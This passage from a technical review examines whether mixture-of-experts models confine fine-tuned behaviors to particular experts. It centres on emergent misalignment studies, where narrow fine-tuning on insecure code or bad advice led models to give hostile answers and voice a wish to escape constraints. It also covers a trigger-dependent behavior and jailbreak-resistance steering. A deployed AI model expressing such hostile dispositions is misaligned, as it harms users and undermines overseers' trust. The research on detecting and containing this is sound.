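ESFT trained a separate copy of the model for each task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, trained one copy of the same model on all six tasks together. The general score for ESFT with the token selection ratio fell from 61.5 with separate copies to 58.4 with one copy, and the score for full fine-tuning fell from 58.8 to 55.5. Choosing experts reduced forgetting in both settings, but a single model with six sets of chosen experts lost about as much general ability as a model fully fine-tuned on one task.

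Their own method, DES-MoE, updates different experts for different domains within one training run. For each domain, it selects the experts that the router picks at least 60% as often as that domain's most-used expert. Training has three phases:

1. For the first fifth of training, it updates the routers and the shared parameters.
2. Up to the 70% mark, it updates the routers and, for each batch, only the experts selected for that batch's domain.
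3. For the rest of training, it updates only those experts.

An extra loss penalizes the routers for moving far from their original choices early in training. DES-MoE scored 51.6 on the trained tasks, and its general ability score stayed at 62.4 after fine-tuning. Without the restriction to each domain's experts, general ability fell to 55.6, and the overlap between the experts used for law and for code rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

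This is the strongest result for keeping domains apart during fine-tuning, but it comes from one model, and the method requires a domain label for every training example. The method also changes the shared parameters in its first phase, so restoring the experts' original weights would not undo all of the training. Li and colleagues did not test random experts, and they expect closely related domains to be harder to separate.

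The results from Marsili and colleagues are less consistent. When they trained on math first, the final math score was 65.2 with chosen experts and 62.4 with full fine-tuning. When they trained on remote sensing, then medicine, then math, the chosen-expert model scored lower than full fine-tuning on both earlier domains, at 50.9 against 53.1 in remote sensing and 51.0 against 52.9 in medicine. The sets chosen for math and medicine shared almost no experts, so having little overlap does not guarantee better retention.

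Training the chosen experts alone also worked poorly in that study. The math score was 52.2, compared with 66.1 when the routers, the attention matrices and the output layer were trained too. Training these shared parts also raised accuracy in the two domains not being targeted, for example from 47.2 to 56.1 after the medical stage. In the ESFT experiments, however, training shared parts lowered general ability. The difference may come from the training method, since Marsili and colleagues used reinforcement learning on tasks that all required reasoning about images and could have benefited from the same shared improvements.

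### Learning less and forgetting less

A model that learns less from fine-tuning may also forget less, so a fair comparison of forgetting would hold the amount of learning constant. The language experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues show this problem.

They first trained OLMoE further on seven languages, then adapted the result to six related ones, such as Estonian, which is related to Finnish. To find an expert's language, they calculated its activation gap:

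gap = (share of tokens it receives from its most frequent language) − (share from its second most frequent)

An expert that received 20% of Finnish tokens, 12% of Hindi tokens, and a smaller share of every other language's tokens would have a gap of 8 points and count as Finnish. To adapt the model to Estonian, they trained the routers in the last two layers and the Finnish experts in those layers with gaps above 1 point, usually five to seven per layer.

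Fine-tuning the selected experts raised the average grammar score from 76.9 to 78.7, while fine-tuning random experts lowered it to 73.8. Expanding the selection to the 20 highest-ranked experts per layer gave 77.7, slightly below the smaller selection. The largest improvement came from adding five experts per layer that were highly active in all seven original languages, which raised the score to 83.6. The model therefore learned a new language best when fine-tuning included experts that it also uses for every other language, which an isolated behavior could not depend on.

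Khandelwal and colleagues measured forgetting by training for longer, on 800 million tokens per language, and retesting the seven original languages. The model averaged 96.6 on those languages before adaptation. The "chosen" columns are for the version that includes the widely shared experts.

| New language | New language, chosen | New language, full | Original seven, chosen | Original seven, full |
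|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 85.9 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| Estonian | 77.0 | 90.9 | 95.8 | 94.1 |
| Marathi | 79.1 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 94.8 |
| Slovak | 89.0 | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.3 |
| Ukrainian | 83.5 | 93.0 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Urdu | 92.4 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 95.6 |

In five of the six runs, training chosen experts preserved the original languages slightly better than full fine-tuning did. But it taught the model much less of the new language. Full fine-tuning on less data might have reached the same level in the new language with no more forgetting, but the study did not test this.

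Training only a few experts does not always confine the damage. In the Marathi run, updating a small part of two layers badly damaged languages that had little to do with the training data. Marathi shares over 90% of its tokens with Hindi, so one would expect Hindi to suffer most. Full fine-tuning followed that pattern, lowering Hindi from 99.1 to 91.7 and leaving Russian almost unchanged. Training chosen experts lowered Hindi only to 97.2 but cut Russian from 96.0 to 71.1 and Czech from 94.0 to 74.4. An unsuitable learning rate might be responsible, since the researchers picked rates in their main experiments by prediction error on the new language alone.

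### Experts that a task rarely uses

All of these methods leave rarely used experts unchanged. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) removed the least used 25% of experts from gpt-oss and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and performance fell by more than 10%. This is a good reason not to overwrite rarely used experts, but it also means a task's behavior can depend on many experts outside the selected set.

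The fine-tuning method ExpertCondenser makes two experts in each layer process every token, though the router still sets their weights. Adjustable biases push experts that are less useful for the task towards inactivity. The two permanent experts get a training signal from every token and are meant to gather knowledge that would otherwise be scattered over rarely used experts. On one set of math tests, OLMoE averaged 70.2 with this method and 65.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. If the method works as intended, it makes behaviors harder to isolate, because it concentrates new learning in experts that process all text.

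He and colleagues also report that ESFT performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or worse. For example, with Qwen3 it averaged 62.7 on science and math tests, compared with 66.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. But they describe ESFT as sending training signals only through the experts that the router picks for each token. The original method selects experts before training and freezes the rest, so these scores may not apply to it.

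### From less forgetting to isolation

Restoring the chosen experts' original weights would remove whatever ESFT taught the model, but only because the method freezes everything else. The same would be true if it trained random experts or only the shared ones.

Text unrelated to the task still reaches the trained experts. Based on the parameter counts in the ESFT study, the trained experts made up about 10% of the routed experts. The router selects six experts per token in each of 26 layers, or 156 in total. Real routing is more selective, but if unrelated text used all the routed experts evenly, about 15 of those selections would be trained experts, compared with about 31 for text from the task.

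In Manzoni's data on OLMoE, the 16 experts used most for a set of Python problems had a Jaccard similarity of 0.13 with the 16 used most for Wikipedia text. Manzoni calls such pairs sharply dissimilar, but two random sets of 16 out of 64 experts would share four on average, for a similarity of about 0.14. The experts used most for code and for Wikipedia therefore overlap about as much as chance would predict.

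Forgetting is a poor measure of isolation because the altered experts may process unrelated text without lowering benchmark scores. A model could learn to add careless advice to its open-ended answers and still pick the right options on a multiple-choice exam. Conversely, an update could damage other abilities, as in the Marathi run, even if the behavior it was meant to teach never appeared outside its own domain.

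Nearly all of these studies trained and tested skills rather than dispositions. As an exception, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of safe responses and measured how often they refused harmful requests. OLMoE refused 99.1% of these requests with LoRA on the busiest experts, attention and routers. It refused 98.4% with LoRA on the busiest experts alone and 98.8% with LoRA on everything. Training a few experts is evidently enough to produce a high refusal rate, but the main comparison omits the rate before training. Because every version scored so close to 100%, the results also can't show which parts of the model refusal depends on.

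## Whether a fine-tuned disposition stays in particular experts

Dispositions are a harder test of isolation than skills such as math or translation, because they can appear on subjects the training examples never mention. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on flawed examples from a narrow domain becomes reckless or hostile in general. Several mixture-of-experts models have become broadly misaligned in this way, although some researchers suspect that such models resist it because the change stays inside a few experts.

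### From insecure code to hostile answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and arguing for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Experts surveyed before publication had found such a result highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

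*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control from the original study. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The two datasets have nearly identical tokens, so a mixture-of-experts model would probably send them through many of the same experts. If so, knowing which experts the training reaches isn't enough to predict whether a disposition will spread.

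To measure misalignment, Betley and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment. On the eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The average alignment score for "What is your wish?" was 32 points lower than the control's, but the score for a message from a bored user was less than 3 points lower.

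Domingues and colleagues use a stricter definition of emergent misalignment than a simple rate of harmful answers. Fine-tuning must have caused the increase in harmful answers, both the question and the harmful content must fall outside the training domain, and the answers must not be bad merely because the model has become less capable. By this definition, a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice is not emergently misaligned merely because it gives more bad medical advice.

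### The compartment hypothesis

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested whether sparser routing reduces emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned three models on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 6.25% of its experts, gpt-oss-20b uses 12.5% and Mixtral uses 25%. Fine-tuning tended to cause less misalignment in the sparser models. The researchers also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data, which is a more direct test of isolation, but the abstract does not give the result.

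Three models are too few to establish a trend, since even a perfect ordering would arise by chance one time in six. They also come from different developers and had different safety training. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* that the unmodified Mixtral responded safely to 66% to 82% of harmful requests in three test sets, while Qwen3 did so for 98% to 100%. Mixtral may have become more misaligned because its safety training was weaker, not because it uses a larger share of its experts.

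In January 2026, a hackathon team ran a larger test on one model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Besides attention and mixture-of-experts layers, it has Mamba layers, which carry a compressed summary of the preceding text from token to token. The team fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and, as a control, on 6,000 examples of secure code. They did this once with LoRA and once by training every weight.

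The original model and 34 versions saved during training each answered 24 questions 50 times, for a total of 42,000 responses. No version's misalignment rate exceeded 0.6%. When the model was fine-tuned with LoRA on insecure code, misaligned responses peaked at 7 of 1,200 partway through training and fell to 1 of 1,200 by the end.

The team's explanation, which they call speculative, is that training on code mostly changes the experts that specialize in code and leaves those that handle conversation and safety largely the same, so the new disposition stays in the code experts. They suggest that the Mamba layers may also help contain it.

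The low rates are compatible with this compartment hypothesis but are not direct evidence for it, because the team measured answers, not which experts had changed. The team also trained every weight, which changed the shared parameters, and earlier evidence suggests that experts used for code process plenty of ordinary prose too. A model could equally give few misaligned answers because it never learned the disposition.

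If the disposition was contained, it should still appear when the model uses its code experts. The Nemotron data provide weak evidence of this. After full training on insecure code, nine of 10,800 responses expressed a wish to be free from constraints, and eight of those were in JSON, a data format that resembles code. But all nine answered the same question. In another code-like format, the model sometimes suggested crimes, but it did so about as often after training on secure code as on insecure code, so an unusual format can produce harmful answers without any new disposition.

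The team also trained only one model per condition, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. A language model judged nine of the 35 versions, while the team checked the other 26 with keyword searches and manual inspection, which could miss harmful answers phrased in ordinary language. They compared Nemotron with GPT-4o as an example of a dense model, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's architecture, so it may not be dense.

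### Mixture-of-experts models that became misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models, seven of which use mixtures of experts. They fine-tuned each on insecure and secure code, using LoRA on the attention and feed-forward matrices. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

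The table shows the average score after secure training minus the average after insecure training. A positive number means insecure code made the model worse. The two runs used different random seeds.

| Mixture-of-experts model | Experts chosen | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 of 256 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 8 of 256 | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
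| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 8 of 128 | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 8 of 128 | +0.29 (p = 0.289) | +0.24 (p = 0.376) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | +0.11 (p = 0.732) | +0.35 (p = 0.299) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs, so routed experts do not reliably prevent the effect. No dense model did so in both runs, though Llama-3.1-70B did in one. This doesn't show that mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable, because the largest dense models had only 70 billion parameters.

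The results also don't fit the idea that sparser routing protects a model. DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b both choose about 3% of their routed experts for each token, but insecure code had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 and no significant effect on gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-20b, the least sparse of the seven models, showed no increase in misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein find that model size predicts the effect better, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, whose size they estimate. They note that earlier research found mixture-of-experts models less vulnerable at small sizes, and suggest that size matters more than architecture. They measure size by total parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, fewer than Llama-3.1-70B, but its average effect was more than twice as large. They acknowledge that the correlation could come from the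 two models with the largest effects or from differences between model families.

The amount of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version of each affected model that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code control. On average, these versions had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1's came after 8 of 40 training steps. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that broad misalignment usually comes from training beyond what the task requires. However, a difference can be real without being statistically significant, so some misalignment may have begun earlier.

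Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a much broader effect than fine-tuning on insecure code. All 12 models, seven of them mixture-of-experts, scored significantly worse on the sentence completions. Some of the decline was close to the training domain, because the test includes sentences about safety and welfare. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is further from medicine, and scores on it fell in four of the seven mixture-of-experts models and three of the five dense ones.

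gpt-oss-20b seemed resistant to insecure code in that study, but it became misaligned in another. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it and four dense models on secure and insecure code. The table gives the number of misaligned answers to the eight original questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
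|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 11 | 81 |

Only the smallest dense model gave more misaligned answers than gpt-oss-20b. Within the Gemma family, larger models gave fewer misaligned answers, but Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite trend across families.

The two studies used different questions and judges, which could explain why they disagree about gpt-oss-20b. Minegishi and colleagues also updated the weights more often, after every 16 examples rather than Schreiber and Goldstein's 128, so they made about eight times as many updates on the same amount of data. This could matter if misalignment appears late in training, although the learning rate also affects the size of each update.

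The gpt-oss result shows that a mixture-of-experts model can learn a broad disposition from insecure code, but not where the model stores that disposition. Minegishi and colleagues use standard names for the attention and feed-forward matrices that LoRA modified, so it is unclear whether the experts' own weights were among them. If LoRA changed only attention, the experts could not have learned the disposition. Kim and colleagues' safety experiments, described earlier, showed that training attention alone can greatly increase unsafe responses.

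### What a fair comparison would require

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of routing, because the models also differ in size, training data and safety training. Sparsity is particularly hard to separate from size. If S is the number of shared parameters and e is the size of one expert added up over all layers, then

total parameters = S + N × e

parameters in use per token = S + k × e

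If S stays fixed, the two totals determine k/N, the share of experts chosen. Making a model sparser therefore changes either its total size or the number of parameters it uses per token.

A matched test would need to compare a mixture-of-experts model with at least two dense models trained on the same data. For a model the size of OLMoE, one dense model would have 1.3 billion parameters, the number OLMoE uses per token, and the other would have 6.9 billion, its total. The mixture-of-experts model should behave like the larger dense model if total size determines misalignment, and like the smaller one if only the parameters in use matter. If it showed less misalignment than both, that would suggest that routing protects the model. A result between the two would be hard to interpret.

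The test could proceed as follows:

1. Give the three models the same instruction and safety training.
2. Fine-tune copies on flawed examples and on good answers to the same prompts, with several random seeds.
3. Compare versions that have learned the narrow task equally well.
4. Measure misalignment outside the training domain, and check separately for changes in ability, coherence and refusals.

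The third step matters because each expert processes only part of the data. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes 6.25% of the tokens, so 6,000 examples give it about as much data as 375 examples would give a dense feed-forward network. After the same number of training steps, a mixture-of-experts model might look safer than a dense one only because its experts have had less training.

Insecure code might be a poor choice for this test, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that it had no consistent effect on models below 200 billion parameters. Bad health advice works better in small models. In experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B gave 297 misaligned answers after being trained on bad health advice, compared with 30 after being trained on correct advice. A test that used bad health advice would have to exclude health questions from the evaluation.

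EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, could supply much of the evaluation. It has 3,202 test items for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and excludes items from the fine-tuning domain. Twelve of its 13 fine-tuning datasets come with a control that has the same prompts but harmless answers. Across eight open models, those with similar overall misalignment rates often differed in which behaviors had changed. A dense model and a mixture-of-experts model could therefore have the same overall rate even if one had become deceptive and the other reckless. The study used one seed per fine-tuned model, so a matched test would still need repeated runs.

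A low rate of misalignment in the mixture-of-experts model would not by itself confirm the compartment hypothesis. Researchers would also have to restore the experts and the shared parameters separately to see which removes the disposition. They could train only selected experts on the flawed examples, as in Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning, and compare that model with one in which only the shared parameters were trained. If the compartment hypothesis is right, the model with only selected experts trained should behave badly mainly on text routed to those experts.

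A model can learn a disposition that ordinary questions don't reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training Qwen3-235B before it became measurably misaligned, then gave it instructions that encouraged bad behavior. Under three such instructions, 43% to 48% of its completions were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the secure-code control. In DeepSeek-V3.1, however, stopping early seemed to prevent most of the change.

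### Shared directions and attention heads

Research on dense models gives a reason to doubt that a disposition would stay in a few experts. Fine-tuning on different subjects appears to strengthen the same internal representation of recklessness, which the model had before fine-tuning.

Nadaf looked for this representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer tokens were identical, the differences between their hidden states reflected the speaker's supposed character. The main directions of difference formed a subspace for each of four domains, including code. These subspaces overlapped strongly, with an average of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random subspaces would score about 0.0008.

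To test whether misalignment depends on these directions, Nadaf removed them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning:

h' = h − V Vᵀ h

The columns of V are unit vectors along the directions to be removed. For example, if h is (3, 4) and the only column of V is (1, 0), then h' is (0, 4).

Removing these directions reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding these directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, removing them during training also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the method blocked learning more generally rather than confining the bad behavior to its domain.

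Editing the weights after fine-tuning worked less well. Nadaf tried three such edits, and none of them removed the disposition. Repairing some of a mixture-of-experts model's experts to make it safe again could fail in the same way if the remaining weights are enough to produce the behavior.

Other studies point to shared representations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) finds that a persona direction causes misalignment in Qwen2.5 models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, attributes much of the effect to a sparse autoencoder feature for a toxic persona, and reports that a few hundred benign examples can restore alignment. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports that preventing fine-tuning from strengthening a fixed set of features cuts emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six training domains.

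Some of the weights involved also seem to be shared across domains. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning weights linked to misalignment in one domain, before any fine-tuning, often reduced the misalignment a model later learned from another. The reduction was partial, so other weights must also contribute.

Minegishi and colleagues explain the spread through the overlapping directions of superposition. If training pushes the hidden state by an amount α along the direction for insecure code, another feature changes by approximately

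change in feature j = α × (d_j · d_insecure)

where the d's are unit vectors for the two features. A toxic feature at right angles to the insecure-code feature would not change, while one with a cosine similarity of 0.17 would rise by 0.17α. In gpt-oss-20b, the average similarity between toxic features and their closest matches was 0.168 for insecure code and 0.076 for secure code. This evidence is correlational, and similarity did not predict the size of the effect well across model families. Llama 3.1 8B had a much higher similarity than gpt-oss-20b, at 0.303, but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers.

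Training may also favor a general change when a narrow one would do. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that models can learn to behave badly only in the training domain, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how fine-tuning changed activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the changes.

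Independently trained models also resemble one another in their attention, which consists of several parallel units called heads in each layer. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They ranked 368 heads in each model by how strongly their output moved the hidden state towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas three randomly chosen sets of five would share about 0.001 heads on average.

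They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Replacing five heads removed much of the misalignment, though the test used only nine prompts. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning stored the disposition in those heads. A head's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so the heads may carry a signal that other parts of the model produce, such as feed-forward networks that fine-tuning changed in earlier layers.

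These dense models have no routed experts, so they can't show where a mixture-of-experts model would store a disposition. But both kinds of model have attention and a shared hidden state. If a mixture-of-experts model also represents recklessness as a direction used in many domains, training its attention to strengthen that direction could affect every subject. If only its code experts learned to strengthen it, the effect would begin only when those experts processed a token, though it could spread from there.

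### Experts linked to existing behaviors

Even if training spreads a disposition through shared parameters, the model could express it mainly through certain experts. Fayyaz and colleagues tested whether choosing different experts changes two behaviors that occur across subjects: refusing harmful requests and staying faithful to a document. A faithful model answers from the document even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, if the document states that Google developed the iPod, a faithful model asked who developed the iPod answers Google.

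To find the experts linked to faithfulness, they gave models the same questions with and without a document that contained the answer. For each expert, they calculated

difference = (share of question tokens received with the document) − (share received without it)

An expert that received 30% of the question tokens with the document and 12% without it would have a difference of 18 percentage points. While a model answered new questions, the experts with the largest positive differences were favored and those with the largest negative differences were suppressed, with no change to the model's weights.

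The table shows the percentage of faithful answers before and after this steering. The last row is for a reading test that checks whether steering harms ordinary question answering.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Documents without the answer | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Documents with altered facts | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
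| Trivia with altered facts | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| Single sentences with altered facts | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Ordinary reading test | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

Steering improved faithfulness by up to 27 percentage points across all the models in the study, which shows that the choice of experts affects the behavior. The question tokens were identical in each pair, so token identity can't explain why the routing differed. Some experts evidently respond to whether the answer is available in the text, whatever its subject.

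To make models respond more safely, Fayyaz and colleagues compared routing during refusals with routing during harmful answers, then steered routing toward the experts associated with refusals. This raised the share of safe responses by up to 20 percentage points. On prompts designed to bypass safety training, Qwen3's safe responses rose from 7% to 27%. Mixtral's rose from 66% to 80% on one set of malicious requests and by 3 to 5 points on three others. In a separate test, the models still answered all 100 harmless requests.

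The safety experts are harder to interpret than the faithfulness experts, because refusals and harmful answers contain different words. An expert that appears to support safety might only process phrases such as "I'm sorry", and favoring it could make a refusal more likely without changing how the model recognizes harm. Fayyaz and colleagues found the experts for both behaviors mostly in the middle layers, where routing depends more on context than in the first layer, so vocabulary may not be the whole explanation.

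Steering can show that experts influence a behavior, but not that they alone produce it. These experiments also involved behaviors the models already had, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would store a new disposition in the same experts.

*RASA* (2026) addresses that question more directly by training selected experts to make models safer. In two mixture-of-experts architectures, this training gave nearly perfect protection against a range of attacks while preserving general abilities. The paper concludes that repairing particular experts works better than updating the whole model. This is good evidence that a few experts can be trained to support a safety disposition, but ordinary fine-tuning might still put the same disposition elsewhere in the model.

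*Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing follows topic, while safety behavior can change with little change in routing. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* reports that a triggered behavior in OLMoE depended largely on one expert.

These two findings are compatible because a router can respond to a trigger in the input as it would to any other recognizable pattern, while carelessness often has no marker in the input.

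## Training models so that routing does isolate

The routers described so far learned how to sort tokens on their own. Developers can instead enforce separation during training by limiting which experts a text can use or which weights it can change. This works fairly well for subjects and languages that someone can label. Dispositions are harder to isolate, but two sets of experiments have confined bad behavior to a removable part of a network.

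### Experts assigned by labeled domain

Developers can sort the training data by domain and give each domain its own expert. DEMix (Gururangan et al., 2021) does this in every layer, while all domains share the attention weights. Disabling a domain's experts produces roughly the same model as training without that domain.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues found in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that the method depends on complete labels. They trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. In each layer, one expert processed the labeled forest stories and another processed everything else. Deleting the forest experts worked when every forest story had a label. When some labels were missing, the model predicted forest stories better after the deletion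 than before. The remaining experts had learned from the unlabeled forest stories, and from far more text overall.

Later methods train the experts separately and then merge them. Branch-Train-MiX (Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) trains copies of one model on different domains, combines their feed-forward networks into mixture-of-experts layers, and then trains a router that chooses experts for each token. This produces a single general model, but the last stage lets text from any domain reach any expert. FlexOlmo (Shi et al., 2025) lets organizations train experts on data they don't want to share. An operator can later leave out an expert, along with whatever it learned from that data.

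Wang and colleagues, who developed EMO, object that both methods need people to define the domains in advance. Domain labels for a whole pretraining corpus are hard to obtain and often ambiguous. Fixed domains are also poorly suited to new uses and limit the full model's performance.

### A proof that experts can divide by task

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove that a one-layer model can give every task its own expert in a simplified language. A task consists of sentence templates, such as "_ is in _", and a table of facts that fill the blanks, such as Paris and France. One attention head represents the template and another represents the subject. The router reads only the template, so "Paris is in" and "Madrid is in" go to the same expert, which looks up the country. That expert needs at most

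neurons = L × T + N

where L is the maximum length of a template, T is the number of templates for the task, and N is a limit on the number of facts. With five templates of up to ten words and a limit of 200 facts, 250 neurons are enough, however many other tasks the model handles.

The proof shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. In experiments on facts from a public database, ordinary training spread each task over several experts, with or without a load-balancing loss. Tasks lined up clearly with experts only when Nandakumar and colleagues added a loss that named the correct expert for every token:

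L_router = − average over tokens x of log p(correct expert for x)

Accuracy was similar with all three training methods. Dividing the work by task therefore barely improved accuracy in this setting, which may be why ordinary training didn't lead to it.

A developer could also have the router choose experts once for a whole text rather than for each token. Nandakumar and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues for the view that routing by token favors shallow syntax, while routing by sequence favors broader subjects. Nandakumar and colleagues did not test this, and Fan and colleagues' own models specialized only weakly by topic.

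### One pool of experts per document

In EMO, the router still selects experts for each token separately, but during training it has to select them from the same pool for all the tokens in a document. This requires only document boundaries, not domain labels, because most documents stay on one subject.

For each document, the router first calculates the usual softmax values p_t(i) for every token t and expert i. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average value over the document. The router then sets the values for all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

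p̂_t(i) = p_t(i) / [ sum over j in D of p_t(j) ] if expert i is in D, and 0 otherwise

Each token goes to the k experts with the highest p̂ values, and the layer weights each of these experts' outputs by its p̂. The next table gives a worked example for a document of two tokens, with four experts, d = 2 and k = 1.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
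| Token B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Token B after rescaling | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. Token B would have gone to expert 4 if routed on its own, but it goes to expert 2 and trains that expert instead.

When trained with a fixed pool size, the model worked badly with any other number of experts. Wang and colleagues therefore draw the pool size d at random for each document, from k up to the total number of routed experts. With k = 8 and 127 routed experts, the average pool holds about 68 experts, so the restriction is mild for many documents.

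They also balance load over the global batch, because balancing over a few documents at a time conflicts with the shared pool and made training unstable.

### What EMO's experts do

Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Both have 14 billion parameters and use 1 billion per token. To test whether a subject needs only a few experts, they ranked the experts by their average softmax values on a small sample from the subject, kept the highest-ranked ones in each layer, and deleted the rest.

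| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 | About 10 |
| 12.5% | About 3 | About 15 |

These figures cover subjects from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. As few as five examples were enough to choose the experts. A more elaborate selection method did not prevent the standard model's scores from dropping. Keeping randomly chosen experts quickly reduced scores to the level of guessing.

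EMO can thus handle a subject without most of its experts, but isolation also requires that deleting the math experts, for example, would remove the model's ability in math and leave other subjects intact. This test doesn't measure that. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in children's products, but they present this as future work.

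Fine-tuning a subset of 32 experts separately and then putting it back into the full model improved the full model, but not to the level of the fine-tuned subset on its own. One possible reason is that the router can send some of the subject's tokens to the other experts once they are available again.

Wang and colleagues grouped tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters according to their routing. In the standard model, the clusters mostly matched grammatical categories, such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names. EMO's clusters matched subjects such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and music. EMO's training partly forces tokens from the same document to cluster together, but it doesn't force different documents about health to use the same experts.

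A comparison of 24 subject categories on 20 million web documents gave a similar result. For most pairs of subjects, the cosine similarity of expert use was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The difference was clearest in later layers. Early layers showed little sorting by subject in either model, so confining a subject to a few experts would be hard there.

EMO's full-model scores are slightly lower than the standard model's on four of five test suites.

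| Test suite | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
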